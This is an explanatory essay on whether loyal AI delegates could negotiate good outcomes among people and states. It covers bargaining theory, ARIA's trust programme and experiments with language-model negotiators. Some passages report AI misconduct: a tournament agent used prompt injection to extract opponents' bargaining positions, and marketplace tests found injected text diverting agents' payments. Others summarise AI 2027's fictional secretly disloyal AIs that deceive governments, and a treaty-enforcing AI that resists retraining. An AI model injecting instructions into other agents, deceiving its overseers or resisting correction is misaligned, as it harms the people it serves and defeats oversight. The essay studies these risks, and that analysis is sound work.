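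Greenblatt also wants to press companies to train AIs to represent individuals loyally, and to make the public more aware of what AI can do. He favours transparency, public demonstrations and frequent releases. Frequent releases would narrow the gap between the AIs people can use and the ones companies keep to themselves. Knowing what AI can do would help people negotiate while they still have some power.

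One commenter doubted that the first proposal would do much, because companies already train their models to be helpful and few people have personal data that would make a retrained model much better for them. The commenter added that AI companies gain power from their profits and from having more advanced AI than the public. Access for retraining fixes neither, the commenter argued, while acknowledging that frequent releases help with the second. Another reader replied that competition between retrained versions could lower prices, and that controlled access would let people use models too dangerous to publish.

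Greenblatt's word "current" matters because a representative can only protect power that someone already has. A person with no savings may still have a vote, but an AI has little to invest or defend for a person with neither. Critics also doubt that ordinary people's AIs could compete with those of companies and states. Kulveit's paper also recommended AI delegates, but in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) he says they aren't "The Solution".

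Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and called his suggestions quick guesses. He doubts these trends would disempower all of humanity, though he thinks a smaller group of people could well end up with most of the power. He is more worried about AIs that aren't loyal at all. He wrote the list for people who are especially concerned about gradual disempowerment and doesn't claim it should be everyone's priority.

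A commenter on Kulveit's paper makes a related argument that assumes less about the AIs. It requires only "baseline alignment", meaning that developers who want to can easily stop their AIs from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements. The commenter also assumes that nobody gives AIs strong property rights before researchers are confident the AIs are aligned, and that no world war threatens to destroy humanity. Under these conditions, owners would know what their AIs were doing and could replace them, and politicians could do the same with the state's AIs. If people were starving while AIs built gold statues, the commenter asks, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end this?

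The commenter was far from certain that the first condition would hold, and saw perhaps a 20% chance that AIs able to replace humans would scheme against their developers. One of the paper's authors accepted that developers could probably prevent serious lying, but thought much of the harm would come from ruthless competition and from statements that are technically true but misleading.

Even if the commenter is right, it follows only that some humans would stay in control, and they could be a tiny class of owners. That isn't enough to show that humanity would bargain its way to anything good. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* (2025), a reader who largely shared Greenblatt's view wrote that humanity's potential would "technically" survive even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who didn't share his ideology. Another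 reader called this disgusting. Greenblatt doesn't defend such an outcome, and he worries about people using AI to seize power.

### A thousand times as much to share

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could make cooperation much more attractive. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which he developed into a 2024 essay with the same title, he asks what would happen if humanity could soon have a thousand times its present resources. He calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia". Billionaires could remain the richest people and build starships, while even the poorest people would have orbital spacecraft.

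His argument uses logarithmic utility, which counts every doubling of wealth as equally valuable. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose two parties each start with half of the world's resources. They can split the future total equally, or one of them can take 90%. The table shows how many times each party's wealth doubles, with a minus sign for a loss.

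| Total resources | Equal split, each party | 90/10 split, larger share | 90/10 split, smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| 50% growth | +0.58 | +1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 times as much | +9.97 | +10.81 | +7.64 |

The party left with 10% is much worse off than before with 50% growth, but 200 times richer with a thousandfold increase. Taking 90% instead of half is always worth 0.85 doublings, which in the last row is a small addition to the almost ten doublings gained by taking half.

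The size of the gain matters because an attempt to take 90% might fail. Suppose failure leaves the greedy party where it started. An equal split is then better for that party on average if the chance of failure is above 59% with 50% growth, or above 8% with a thousandfold increase. If failure could mean a war that leaves everyone poorer, an even smaller chance would be enough. Drexler's argument therefore assumes that people will see that greed is a bad bet, but not that they will become generous.

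Drexler thinks the formula may understate his case, because most people would care more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling a huge windfall. But he says it matters that people face one big decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about 17 successive increases of 50%. If the parties bargain over each one separately and ignore those still to come, they are in the middle row of the table every time, where greed is much more tempting. Two companies that think only about their next product could therefore race all the way to abundance. In his talk, Drexler suggested drafting agreements in advance, so that governments would have them ready when they saw how quickly AI was changing the economy.

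Some people want things that growth can't provide. One is status, since not everyone can be richer than their neighbours, though Drexler thinks high living standards would make this matter less. He considers the desire for power over other people a more serious problem. Growth can't provide security either, because a rival's share of resources may matter a great deal if the rival could use it to attack. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his ideas, Drexler says abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Besides abundance, governments would need defences that work and a way to check that nobody was preparing to strike.

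In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler imagines two great powers that can each cooperate or seek domination. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each might win 100 or lose 100, and neither can tell which. Drexler jokes that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

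Taken literally, these numbers produce the same trap as those in the table for Ash and Birch. A state gains 5 by seeking domination if its rival cooperates. If its rival seeks domination, the state avoids a certain loss of 100 by doing the same. Abundance has almost removed the reward for cheating, but a state that trusts a cheat still loses everything. A penalty slightly above 5 would deter a state from cheating a cooperative rival, but only if the rival could detect the cheating and survive long enough to impose the penalty.

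Drexler says that states with mutual confidence would choose to cooperate, but he sees several reasons why they lack it. Leaders may not realise that AI could make strong defences possible, military institutions expect contests to have a winner and a loser, and each side fears that the other will exploit any concession. He proposes that a state that understands the benefits of cooperation should press its rival to cooperate too. It could do this mainly by pointing out that the arms race might destroy them both. He thinks this is less provocative and more credible than threatening punishment.

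Drexler also suggests that people could control AI by organising many systems like the departments of a large institution, with some proposing plans, others criticising them, and others carrying out limited tasks. Humans would choose between the plans. He thinks this arrangement could be trustworthy even if no single AI in it was, so his account doesn't require every AI to be loyal to someone.

### The argument in seven premises

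The accounts can be combined into a fuller argument:

1. Each AI is loyal to its principal and competent enough to serve that principal well.
2. Everyone who matters to the outcome has such an AI.
3. The AIs can find agreements that make all the parties better off.
4. The parties can verify and enforce these agreements.
5. The principals authorise their AIs to accept them.
6. All this happens in time.
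7. What the parties agree to is good.

If all seven premises are true, people with loyal AIs can bargain their way to good outcomes. Krier, Greenblatt and Drexler don't set out their arguments this way, and each argument depends on some premises more than others.

| Premise | Krier | Greenblatt | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loyal AIs | Yes, within the law and the provider's terms | Yes | No, but people must be able to steer AI systems |
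| 2. Everyone has one | Yes | Yes, and it must be competitive | No, though the great powers need capable AI |
| 3. Better agreements | Yes | Only for problems that need coordination | Yes |
| 4. Verification and enforcement | Yes, with courts | Property and voting rights must hold | Yes, with inspections and strong defences |
| 5. Authorisation | Yes | People must use their AI's help | Yes, from governments |
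| 6. In time | Partly, since small disputes can come first | Yes, before people lose their power | Yes, before a disastrous conflict |
| 7. Good agreements | Yes, with law and votes for what markets can't decide | Not for his narrower claim | Yes, almost everyone must be better off |

The first premise includes competence because a loyal AI can still give bad advice. The second is vague about who "matters", which depends on the problem. For an arms treaty, it might be enough for two governments to have an AI, but in Krier's street example, everyone who breathes the air needs one. Agreements among other people could leave anyone without an AI worse off.

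One author of Kulveit's paper, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, wasn't sure that the third premise holds, even though better negotiators should find better deals. He thought the main question was whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. He imagined rival states with highly capable AI diplomats, who might end their arms race or might instead compete to be the first to commit to positions they couldn't abandon. Even if the AIs found a good power-sharing deal, a less capable side might reject it because it was complicated and they feared losing power later.

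Time is a smaller problem for agreements that people can start making now. In the discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, someone who liked much of Krier's account asked why anyone should wait for AI that can do everything a human can, when many of the tools for better coordination already exist. Starting now helps with parking disputes and perhaps with planning a city, but an arms treaty has to be ready before one side thinks it can win.

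An agreement that meets the first six premises might still harm outsiders or rest on mistaken wishes. The last premise is easy to miss because the other six already seem to guarantee a good outcome. Some supporters also hope that people with different moral views could trade, each giving way on what matters less to them. Whether the result is good would still depend on which views were represented and how much power their holders had.

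The seven premises have to be judged case by case, since they could all be true for traffic on one street and false for nuclear weapons. The three accounts could support each other. Greenblatt's representatives could protect people's power while Krier's delegates worked out deals, and Drexler's abundance would give everyone a strong reason to accept them. But Krier needs a state to enforce the deals, and states have no such enforcer above them. For the most dangerous races between states, the combined argument therefore depends on governments being able to verify each other's conduct and defend themselves against any that cheat.

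## How would AI delegates find, make and enforce agreements?

A dispute between neighbours should be easier for AI delegates to settle than an arms race. In a modern version of Coase's example, a confectioner's noisy machines disturb the doctor next door, who has a right to quiet. The machines earn him £100 a week and the noise costs her £60 a week, so both would be better off if he paid her a weekly fee between those amounts to run them. Each has an AI delegate, and the two delegates negotiate through a mediator, a third AI that belongs to neither side.

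ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme thesis by Obadia and Nicola Greco, plans tools that would let AI agents learn what their users require, negotiate, choose a secure way to carry out the deal and report back. Obadia and Greco say the agents must also be aligned and intelligent, but leave both problems to the AI industry. They think they can make progress on coordination even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". Their tools would help loyal AIs make deals, but wouldn't solve the problem of making AIs loyal to their users.

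### From a complaint to a contract

The doctor's delegate starts by finding out what she wants. It reads her diary and messages, then asks about anything it can't work out, such as whether she minds the noise on days when she has no patients. Krier points to research that turns a few of someone's choices into written principles, which an AI can use to reconstruct their other preferences. ARIA lists basic open questions about this step, including whether an agent can fill gaps and resolve contradictions in a user's wishes without pestering them. Nobody yet knows how to train an AI that reliably serves a person's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the moment.

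How much people value something can also depend on whether they already have it. The doctor might want £60 a week to give up her quiet, but pay only £30 for the same quiet if she didn't have it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct for it or represent people as they are. A delegate that corrected the doctor's price to £30 might accept a fee she would find insulting.

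The delegates then talk to the mediator in confidence. The doctor needs this privacy because the confectioner would offer £61 if he knew she would take £60. For a small dispute, both sides might trust the company that runs the mediator. With more at stake, they could use secure hardware, which seals off a computation even from the machine's owner, or cryptography that can process encrypted data and prove that a program ran as promised. According to ARIA, secure hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees, while the cryptography is still too cumbersome for many uses. Neither can yet provide the security a high-stakes negotiation would need.

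Delegates might also use their messages to manipulate each other. For example, the confectioner's delegate might hide an instruction in a draft contract that tricks the doctor's delegate into revealing her lowest price. ARIA hasn't settled whether delegates should talk freely or use a restricted language that makes such tricks harder.

Next, the mediator searches for a deal. It might learn that the doctor visits patients elsewhere every morning, so the confectioner could run the machines for free until noon and pay only for the afternoons. An AI can compare thousands of possible deals, and current language models can already do a basic version of this work. But the mediator depends on what the two sides tell it.

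Suppose the mediator sets the fee halfway between the two stated limits. If both are honest, the fee is £80. If the doctor's delegate claims that she needs £90, the fee rises to £95 and she gains £15 a week. But if the confectioner's delegate also claims that he can pay no more than £70, the mediator finds no deal and the machines stay off. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part. Their proof applies when each side alone knows what the trade is worth to it and nobody can be sure beforehand that the trade is worthwhile. In those cases, an unsubsidised procedure can make lying less profitable or less common, but can't eliminate it without losing some good deals.

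Once the mediator has a proposal, the doctor's delegate brings it to her and explains what it would have to risk to get more. It might also consult her earlier if something important came up and it couldn't predict her answer. ARIA wants these reports to be short and easy to check, and asks whether an agent could prove what it did during the negotiation. Asking for approval makes sense for a contract that lasts years, but nobody will read a proposal about two pence worth of diesel fumes, so people would have to set their delegate's mandate for small deals in advance. ARIA wants its tools to handle even major interactions without regular human intervention, which makes it more important that the delegate understands its principal before it negotiates.

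### Keeping the other side to its word

A sound meter is enough to show whether the confectioner keeps his machines off in the afternoon, but monitoring is harder when the evidence is secret. If Ash and Birch agree to test their AI systems for six months before release, each needs proof that the other is doing so, but neither wants to show its rival how its system works. To check on Birch, they could jointly hire an AI auditor to examine all of Birch's records. The auditor would answer only the questions both companies had agreed on, state whether it had received full access, and then delete the data.

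Birch might still prepare a convincing set of false records. A useful auditor would have to detect these very reliably, and no current system can. Physical evidence could also be faked or altered. ARIA asks how an agent could know that a sensor reading is authentic or that nobody has tampered with a biological sample, and it wants to fund research on security methods that use the physical properties of objects.

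An AI arbitrator could settle disputes about whether someone broke a contract. Before the parties sign, it would read the contract and have both sides confirm its interpretation. In a dispute, it would collect documents, interview the parties and publish its reasons. The loser could pay for a more thorough review, then for a human one, and finally go to court. Current language models can do basic versions of the reading, interviewing and reasoning, but they aren't yet good enough at judging serious cases or weighing conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world. Nobody can prove that such an arbitrator is neutral, and courts would have to recognise its decisions.

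Payment is the easiest step, because software can hold a deposit in escrow and release it when the arbitrator rules. But the software can only take what a party has deposited, which is enough for a dispute over a noisy machine but not when someone can gain more by cheating than they could ever deposit.

The same components could serve larger groups. An AI could interview 300 people separately and redraft a proposal until most of them could accept it. It could also examine a public body's internal records in a sealed environment and warn an inspector when they contradicted the body's public statements. In both cases, the designers have to restrict access to the data enough to limit surveillance, but not so much that criminals or companies can collude more easily.

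ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to develop this technology. It plans an "Arena" in which AI agents will run businesses in a small physical economy, selling real products and operating machines. In the programme's competitions, agents will score points for completing tasks and obeying their users' security rules, while attackers try to make them break those rules. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an early exploratory project for the programme by Marro and two colleagues, studied whether AI agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow contracts. The funding shows that people take this technology seriously, but most of it still has to be built.

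### The homeowners' club

Agreements become harder when many people can each block them. If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to consent to an ugly building, any one homeowner can demand a huge payment. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately states the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same "common clearing price". Krier says homeowners then do best by stating their true minimum, because an inflated number can make the deal fail but can't increase their own payment.

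Suppose three homeowners would sell for no less than $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 respectively, and the developer would pay up to $240,000 in total. If all three must consent and all receive the same price, that price has to be at least $60,000. If everyone is honest, each gets $60,000 and the developer pays $180,000. But if the third homeowner claims to need $75,000, the price rises to $75,000 each. The developer still accepts, because the total is only $225,000, and she gains $15,000 by lying. Either of the others could have done the same. The only reason for any of them to hold back is that a claim above $80,000 would end the deal, and they don't know where that limit is.

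Krier's claim does hold for a different kind of club, one where the developer needs only two of the three houses. The software can then pay both sellers whatever the third homeowner asked for. A seller's own number determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives, so she has no reason to inflate it. Homeowners also have no reason to lie if someone names a price before they say anything, since each only has to answer yes or no. But a price of $55,000 would then fail because the third homeowner would refuse it, even though a higher price would have suited everybody.

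Paying everyone the same price also prevents some good deals. The three honest minimums add up to $150,000, but the developer pays $180,000 at the common price. A developer who could pay at most $165,000 would walk away, even though that would cover all three minimums. The software could pay the homeowners different amounts based on their own minimums, but then all three would have a reason to overstate theirs.

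Krier's answer to extreme claims is a self-assessed tax, which economists associate with Arnold Harberger. Homeowners regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim. At an illustrative rate of 2% a year, someone who demands $10 million owes $200,000 a year. But the third homeowner's more modest lie would cost her only $300 a year in extra tax, and it could bring her $15,000. The tax would discourage extreme bluffs but still leave people a reason to tell smaller lies. A homeowner who sincerely wouldn't leave for less than $10 million would also owe as much as one who was bluffing.

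Krier would also make a group that blocks a project compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who would have had lower rents. This would discourage unreasonable vetoes. But making homeowners pay for a veto takes away part of their right to refuse, and Krier had presented the club as a way to bargain without surrendering property rights.

### Why two sides may fight when a deal exists

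The homeowner could profit from lying because nobody else knew her true minimum. The same kind of ignorance can cause a war between states. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon modeled why rational governments might fight even though war destroys things they could have divided between them.

Two states, A and B, want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. On average, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both of them than war. But suppose B underestimates A:

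| A's chance of winning, according to B | Least that A will accept | Most that B will concede | Deals that avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | A gets 50 to 70 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 50 | A gets exactly 50 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 40 | None |

In the last row, B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it will concede no more than 40. In general, the two sides can avoid war only if the difference between their estimates of A's chances, multiplied by the value of the prize, is no greater than the combined cost of fighting. With these numbers, the estimates can differ by up to 0.2.

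Talking more doesn't solve this, because A would claim to be strong even if it were weak. A might have a secret weapon that would convince B, but revealing it would let B prepare for it. A confidential AI auditor could help by inspecting A's forces and telling B only how likely A was to win. A could then prove its strength without revealing the weapon. But both states would have to trust the auditor, and A would want to make its forces look stronger than they were. AIs may also get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception.

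Even perfect information wouldn't be enough if the states couldn't bind themselves. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely about AI risk, gives an example in which everyone knows that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. Each could save $1 trillion if they rolled a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, it can still start the war. That raises B's overall chance of being taken over from 0.9 to 0.99, so B won't agree to roll. B also can't count on compensation for surrendering, because A could take it back once in charge.

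The problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. In Fearon's example, suppose a new AI will raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A will then be able to demand between 80 and 100, leaving B with at most 20, while B expects 30 from fighting now. If most of the territory's value lies in the future, B will prefer to fight now even if A sincerely offers 40, because nothing stops A from demanding more next year. AI systems improve quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, so competitors who rely on them could face this problem repeatedly.

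Ash and Birch also have a commitment problem, since they know all the numbers in their table and still can't rely on each other to keep an agreement. Their deposit works only as long as the gain from cheating stays small and a court can keep the money. If winning the race were worth hundreds instead of 8, or made the winner too powerful for any court to control, the deposit would no longer deter cheating.

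### An AI that enforces the treaty

AIs may be able to make promises that people can't. According to ARIA, an agent might let others read its code and simulate what it will do, prove that it has erased a secret, or permanently limit its own actions. Birch's AI could use such methods to show Ash that it will always be careful. But if Birch can switch that AI off and install another, Ash has learned very little about Birch.

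To bind Birch itself, the AI would have to keep enforcing the agreement after Birch ordered it to stop. This is awkward for an argument about loyal AIs, because by then Birch wants to cheat. The arrangement is legitimate because Birch chose to be bound, much as a person going to a party might give a friend their car keys and tell the friend to ignore later requests. But the AI is still putting Birch's earlier wish above its present one. An AI that enforces treaties therefore needs a kind of independence from its principals that an ordinary delegate lacks.

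AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, describes how two countries might jointly design an AI to carry out their treaty, then gradually replace their existing AIs with it. If one country cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of its rival's systems plus the 30% of its own that now enforce the treaty. At the start, few of a cheating country's own systems would oppose it, but it would still face a rival with all its original forces. Once most systems on both sides have been replaced, the new ones would also search for hidden data centres. The forecasters consider the joint design impossible today but easy once someone has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI. They expect the replacement to be tricky even then.

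The scenario has two endings, and an AI called Consensus-1 appears in both. In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both secretly disloyal. They persuade their governments to accept Consensus-1 as a guardian of both nations, but build it to serve their own goals, and it later kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI is loyal and the Chinese one isn't, and Consensus-1 enforces the treaty even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later story written with the same team, three AIs, one of them loyal, create a Consensus-1 that enforces their bargain impartially. It depends on special chips that take nearly a year to make, and for the first few months the governments have to enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The loyal AI secures a quarter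 of outer space for its side, and the disloyal ones take the rest.

These stories aren't evidence that such an AI would work. *AI 2027 Response* accepts that two AIs might want a joint successor, but raises significant doubts about how they would carry out and enforce the plan. The stories are still useful because they illustrate how disloyal AIs could use the same method to make a binding deal with each other, and how governments might not notice the difference. A government would therefore have to check the new AI without relying only on the AIs that designed it.

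### Can people leave the design to their AIs?

Kosoy suggested in 2021 that loyal AIs could design more cooperative successors, in which case people wouldn't need to solve the problems above themselves. Dai thinks people usually have more trouble enforcing a deal than agreeing on how to split its benefits. Everyone in a large company might be better off if they all stopped shirking and fighting over status, but nobody can enforce such a deal. Universities reward researchers for publishing papers partly because papers are easy to count, while an agreement to reward work on the most important problems would be hard to enforce. If AIs could easily check and bind each other, they might avoid much of this waste. Dai also suggests that AIs might be able to examine their own goals precisely enough to use mathematical bargaining rules, though he said he hadn't thought about this much.

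Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that people can't safely leave the matter to AIs, even if the AIs are aligned and extremely intelligent. In Fearon's example, A's AI might believe that the sides should share the gains from peace equally, which gives A 60. B's AI might believe that they should divide the territory equally, which gives A 50. Both sides would do at least as well under either division as they could expect to in a war. But if each AI refuses to accept less than it considers fair, war follows. Being more intelligent wouldn't help them determine which rule is correct, because both are reasonable.

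An AI might stick to its rule even when refusal means war, because an AI that accepts any offer is easy to exploit. It could have learned to do this in training, copied it from people or been given the rule by its developers. Torges adds that AIs with different starting assumptions can interpret the same evidence differently, so one may take the other's sincere threat for a bluff. Torges also argues that if the two AIs try to choose a common rule, each will prefer the one that favours its side. They then have a second bargaining problem, which they can't settle without yet another rule.

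Torges compares the AIs to people from different cultures. In one common experiment, a player offers to share some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer among Western students is usually between 42% and 48%, but in fifteen small-scale societies the averages ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges also cites findings that people tend to cooperate less with people from other cultures than with their own group. He considers this weak evidence, because the participants may simply distrust strangers. But it gives some reason to worry about AIs that each learned to bargain at a different company.

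Torges's regress shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that failure is likely. People face the same regress and still make treaties, often by settling on an obvious compromise such as an equal split or an existing border. Torges acknowledges that AIs might reason together about which rule both could accept, but says developers can't assume that training will produce such AIs. Loyal AIs could also ask their principals whether 10 points of territory were worth a war. That would help if the principals didn't want their AIs to be so stubborn, but less if they did. Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came close to a nuclear war that they would have considered a catastrophe.

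Torges would rather have developers act early. They don't yet know which bargaining rule will favour them, so they have less reason to argue about it than their AIs will later. They could test their AIs against each other before release and agree on compatible training methods, or build a single shared system. An agreement on compatible methods would need little enforcement, since a company that broke it would endanger itself as well. He thinks developers might also fail to agree, especially in a close race.

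Early choices matter even more if AIs can make commitments that nobody can undo, like the hair-trigger threats of retaliation in the 2021 "flash war" story. Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to give such power to AIs so bad at forecasting danger. That is a fair answer about incompetent AIs, but a skilled AI might make such a commitment to get a better deal. If A's AI irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 69 of the 100, B's best choice is to take the remaining 31, since war would give it only 30. B's AI could likewise commit first and leave A with 51. If both AIs commit before either learns what the other has done, A and B go to war. A government could forbid its own AI to make irrevocable threats, but it would then be vulnerable to threats from a rival that hadn't. The two governments would have to agree on a ban before either AI had committed itself.

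## What have experiments with AI negotiators found?

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had language models bargain with each other, mostly in simulated markets and in one case over people's real belongings. The models could make ordinary deals without human help, but they overlooked good offers, gave away information they were supposed to keep private, and got worse prices when the other side had a better model.

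### Barter without money

Imas and Krishnan, an economist and a blogger, ran the most direct test of whether easy negotiation is enough. They set up a small barter economy of AI agents, each of which started with one good and wanted a different one. Agents could take one action per round and had plenty of time. An agent succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

With very few agents, this worked. With 8 to 12 agents, the success rate fell below 50%.

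Barter is hard because a swap needs two parties who each want what the other has. If an apple farmer wants a chicken and its owner wants an electric toothbrush, the farmer first has to find someone who will trade a toothbrush for apples. If 12 agents want goods at random, the one who has what you want has a 1 in 11 chance of wanting what you have, so most agents need a chain of swaps. There are also 66 possible pairs of traders among 12 agents, compared with one pair when there are two agents.

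Imas and Krishnan then tried to make the problem easier. Adding an all-knowing central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents give each other IOUs led to a few more trades, but the agents never used the IOUs as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would help. Finally, Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. The success rate rose to 100%, and the work needed grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

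If everyone could get what they wanted through the exchange, there was presumably an allocation that satisfied everyone. A planner that knew what each agent wanted could have worked it out by hand, by giving each good to the agent that wanted it. The planner's poor result was therefore due more to the models' limitations than to the difficulty of the problem, and a better model might do much better.

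The agents' failure to invent money matters more for the larger argument, because Kosoy hoped that loyal AIs would design whatever cooperation requires. But nobody had asked these agents to design a market, and each was only trying to get the good it wanted. The failure isn't a serious problem for Krier, whose street already has prices and courts. Imas and Krishnan expect institutions for AI agents to develop much faster than human ones did, because the agents can draw on everything people have already learned, but think people will have to supply the payment systems, marketplaces and ways of tracking reputation for now. They also assumed an exchange that worked perfectly, which a real one wouldn't.

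### Too many restaurants

An agent with money and a working marketplace may still miss the best deal. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as some small open ones, and ran each experiment five times. The customers were looking for Mexican food or building contractors. One wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

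Each customer valued a complete order at twice its usual price, and an incomplete one at nothing. If the flautas usually cost $11, buying them at that price left the customer $11 better off at the right restaurant, but $11 worse off at one without live music. So an agent had to ask the businesses about details that weren't in the search results.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest place with the right menu and never asks about anything else. This is good evidence that conversations between agents can uncover useful information.

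But longer lists of search results led to worse choices. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't help.

One likely reason is that the agents took the first offer they received. In a separate test, they chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices. Part of the case for AI delegates is that they have time to compare all the offers, whereas a busy person might sensibly take the first acceptable one. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the design of their market contributed to the problem. The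 agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. Requiring agents to wait for several offers might fix much of the problem.

*The Coasean Singularity?* expects AI agents to be far more patient than experiments have found them to be. Since an agent loses very little by waiting, it could haggle with many sellers at once and start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half in advance. It could also keep people from choosing phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. And it could rank thousands of jobs for its user, which would make it practical to use matching methods that need everyone's full list of preferences.

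The same chapter predicts that easier communication will cause new problems. Suppose 100 people are competing for 100 jobs. If each person applies for five, each job gets an average of five applications. If AI makes applying effortless and everyone applies for everything, each job gets 100 applications, but there are still only 100 jobs. Every applicant has made hiring harder for employers and other applicants. This is an externality created by lower transaction costs, which were supposed to help people deal with externalities.

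The economists expect online platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, an internet company, already lets websites charge AI programs that visit them. Sellers may also find new ways to hide their true prices. Prices for the same product mostly didn't converge with the arrival of the internet, though many economists had expected them to. The chapter leaves open whether people will be better off overall.

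### Budgets, secrets and tricks

A delegate also has to stick to its instructions when the other side pushes back. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Automated but Risky Game* by having AI buyers and sellers haggle over real cars, electronic devices and homes. The buyer had a budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family played both roles against every model, including itself. With 50 products and five budgets, that makes 20,250 negotiations if the researchers ran every combination.

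The buyers had instructions to reject any price above the budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget about 12% of the time, and GPT-3.5 about 6%. Most of the newer models did better, but the more skilled negotiators weren't always more obedient. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall and still went over budget 2.7% of the time, while the less skilled GPT-4o-mini did so only 0.4% of the time.

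Some buyers even paid more than the listed retail price. This often happened after the buyer told the seller its budget, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, and the seller, which had asked for the figure, based its price on it. Buyers with generous budgets also settled sooner than buyers with tight ones, and their average discount was up to 9 percentage points smaller. So a person who truthfully tells their AI that they can afford more may pay more. Other buyers haggled for too long, continuing after the seller had named its final price until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

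These agents may have been loyal in Christiano's sense, like an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges, but that doesn't help the person who has to pay the bill. A budget is about the simplest instruction a person can give an agent, because it is a single number. An agent that sometimes exceeds its budget isn't ready to follow hundreds of conditions, some of which the person has never put into words.

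A rival can also cause such failures on purpose. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that captured the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means inserting text that another AI mistakes for an instruction, to get its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed it could, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

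This agent didn't win overall, because the tournament also counted opponents' ratings of the experience, and the agent's were in the bottom 4%. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation, working out its own aims and limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this analysis. It reached a deal 81% of the time, created more total value than almost any other agent, and still kept a large share for itself.

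The success of careful preparation is encouraging, but it was partly due to the scoring rules. A principal who cared only about money and would never meet the other side again would have picked the agent that cheated. An honest agent therefore needs good defences, or a market in which a bad reputation is a serious disadvantage.

To test whether customers' AIs could resist manipulation, Bansal and colleagues put false claims in some businesses' descriptions, including invented awards, fake customer reviews and warnings that rival restaurants would give people food poisoning. They also tried prompt injection, with text that imitated official instructions to the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that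 sophisticated agents will resist advertising that contains no real information. That fits the best models in this test but not the weaker ones, and a real fraudster would keep trying new tricks until one worked.

### What a better model is worth

Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of having the weaker negotiator. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model because it had consistently outperformed GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models, and they compared 39 purchases that every pairing of models completed. The table shows some of the results.

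| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from the retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

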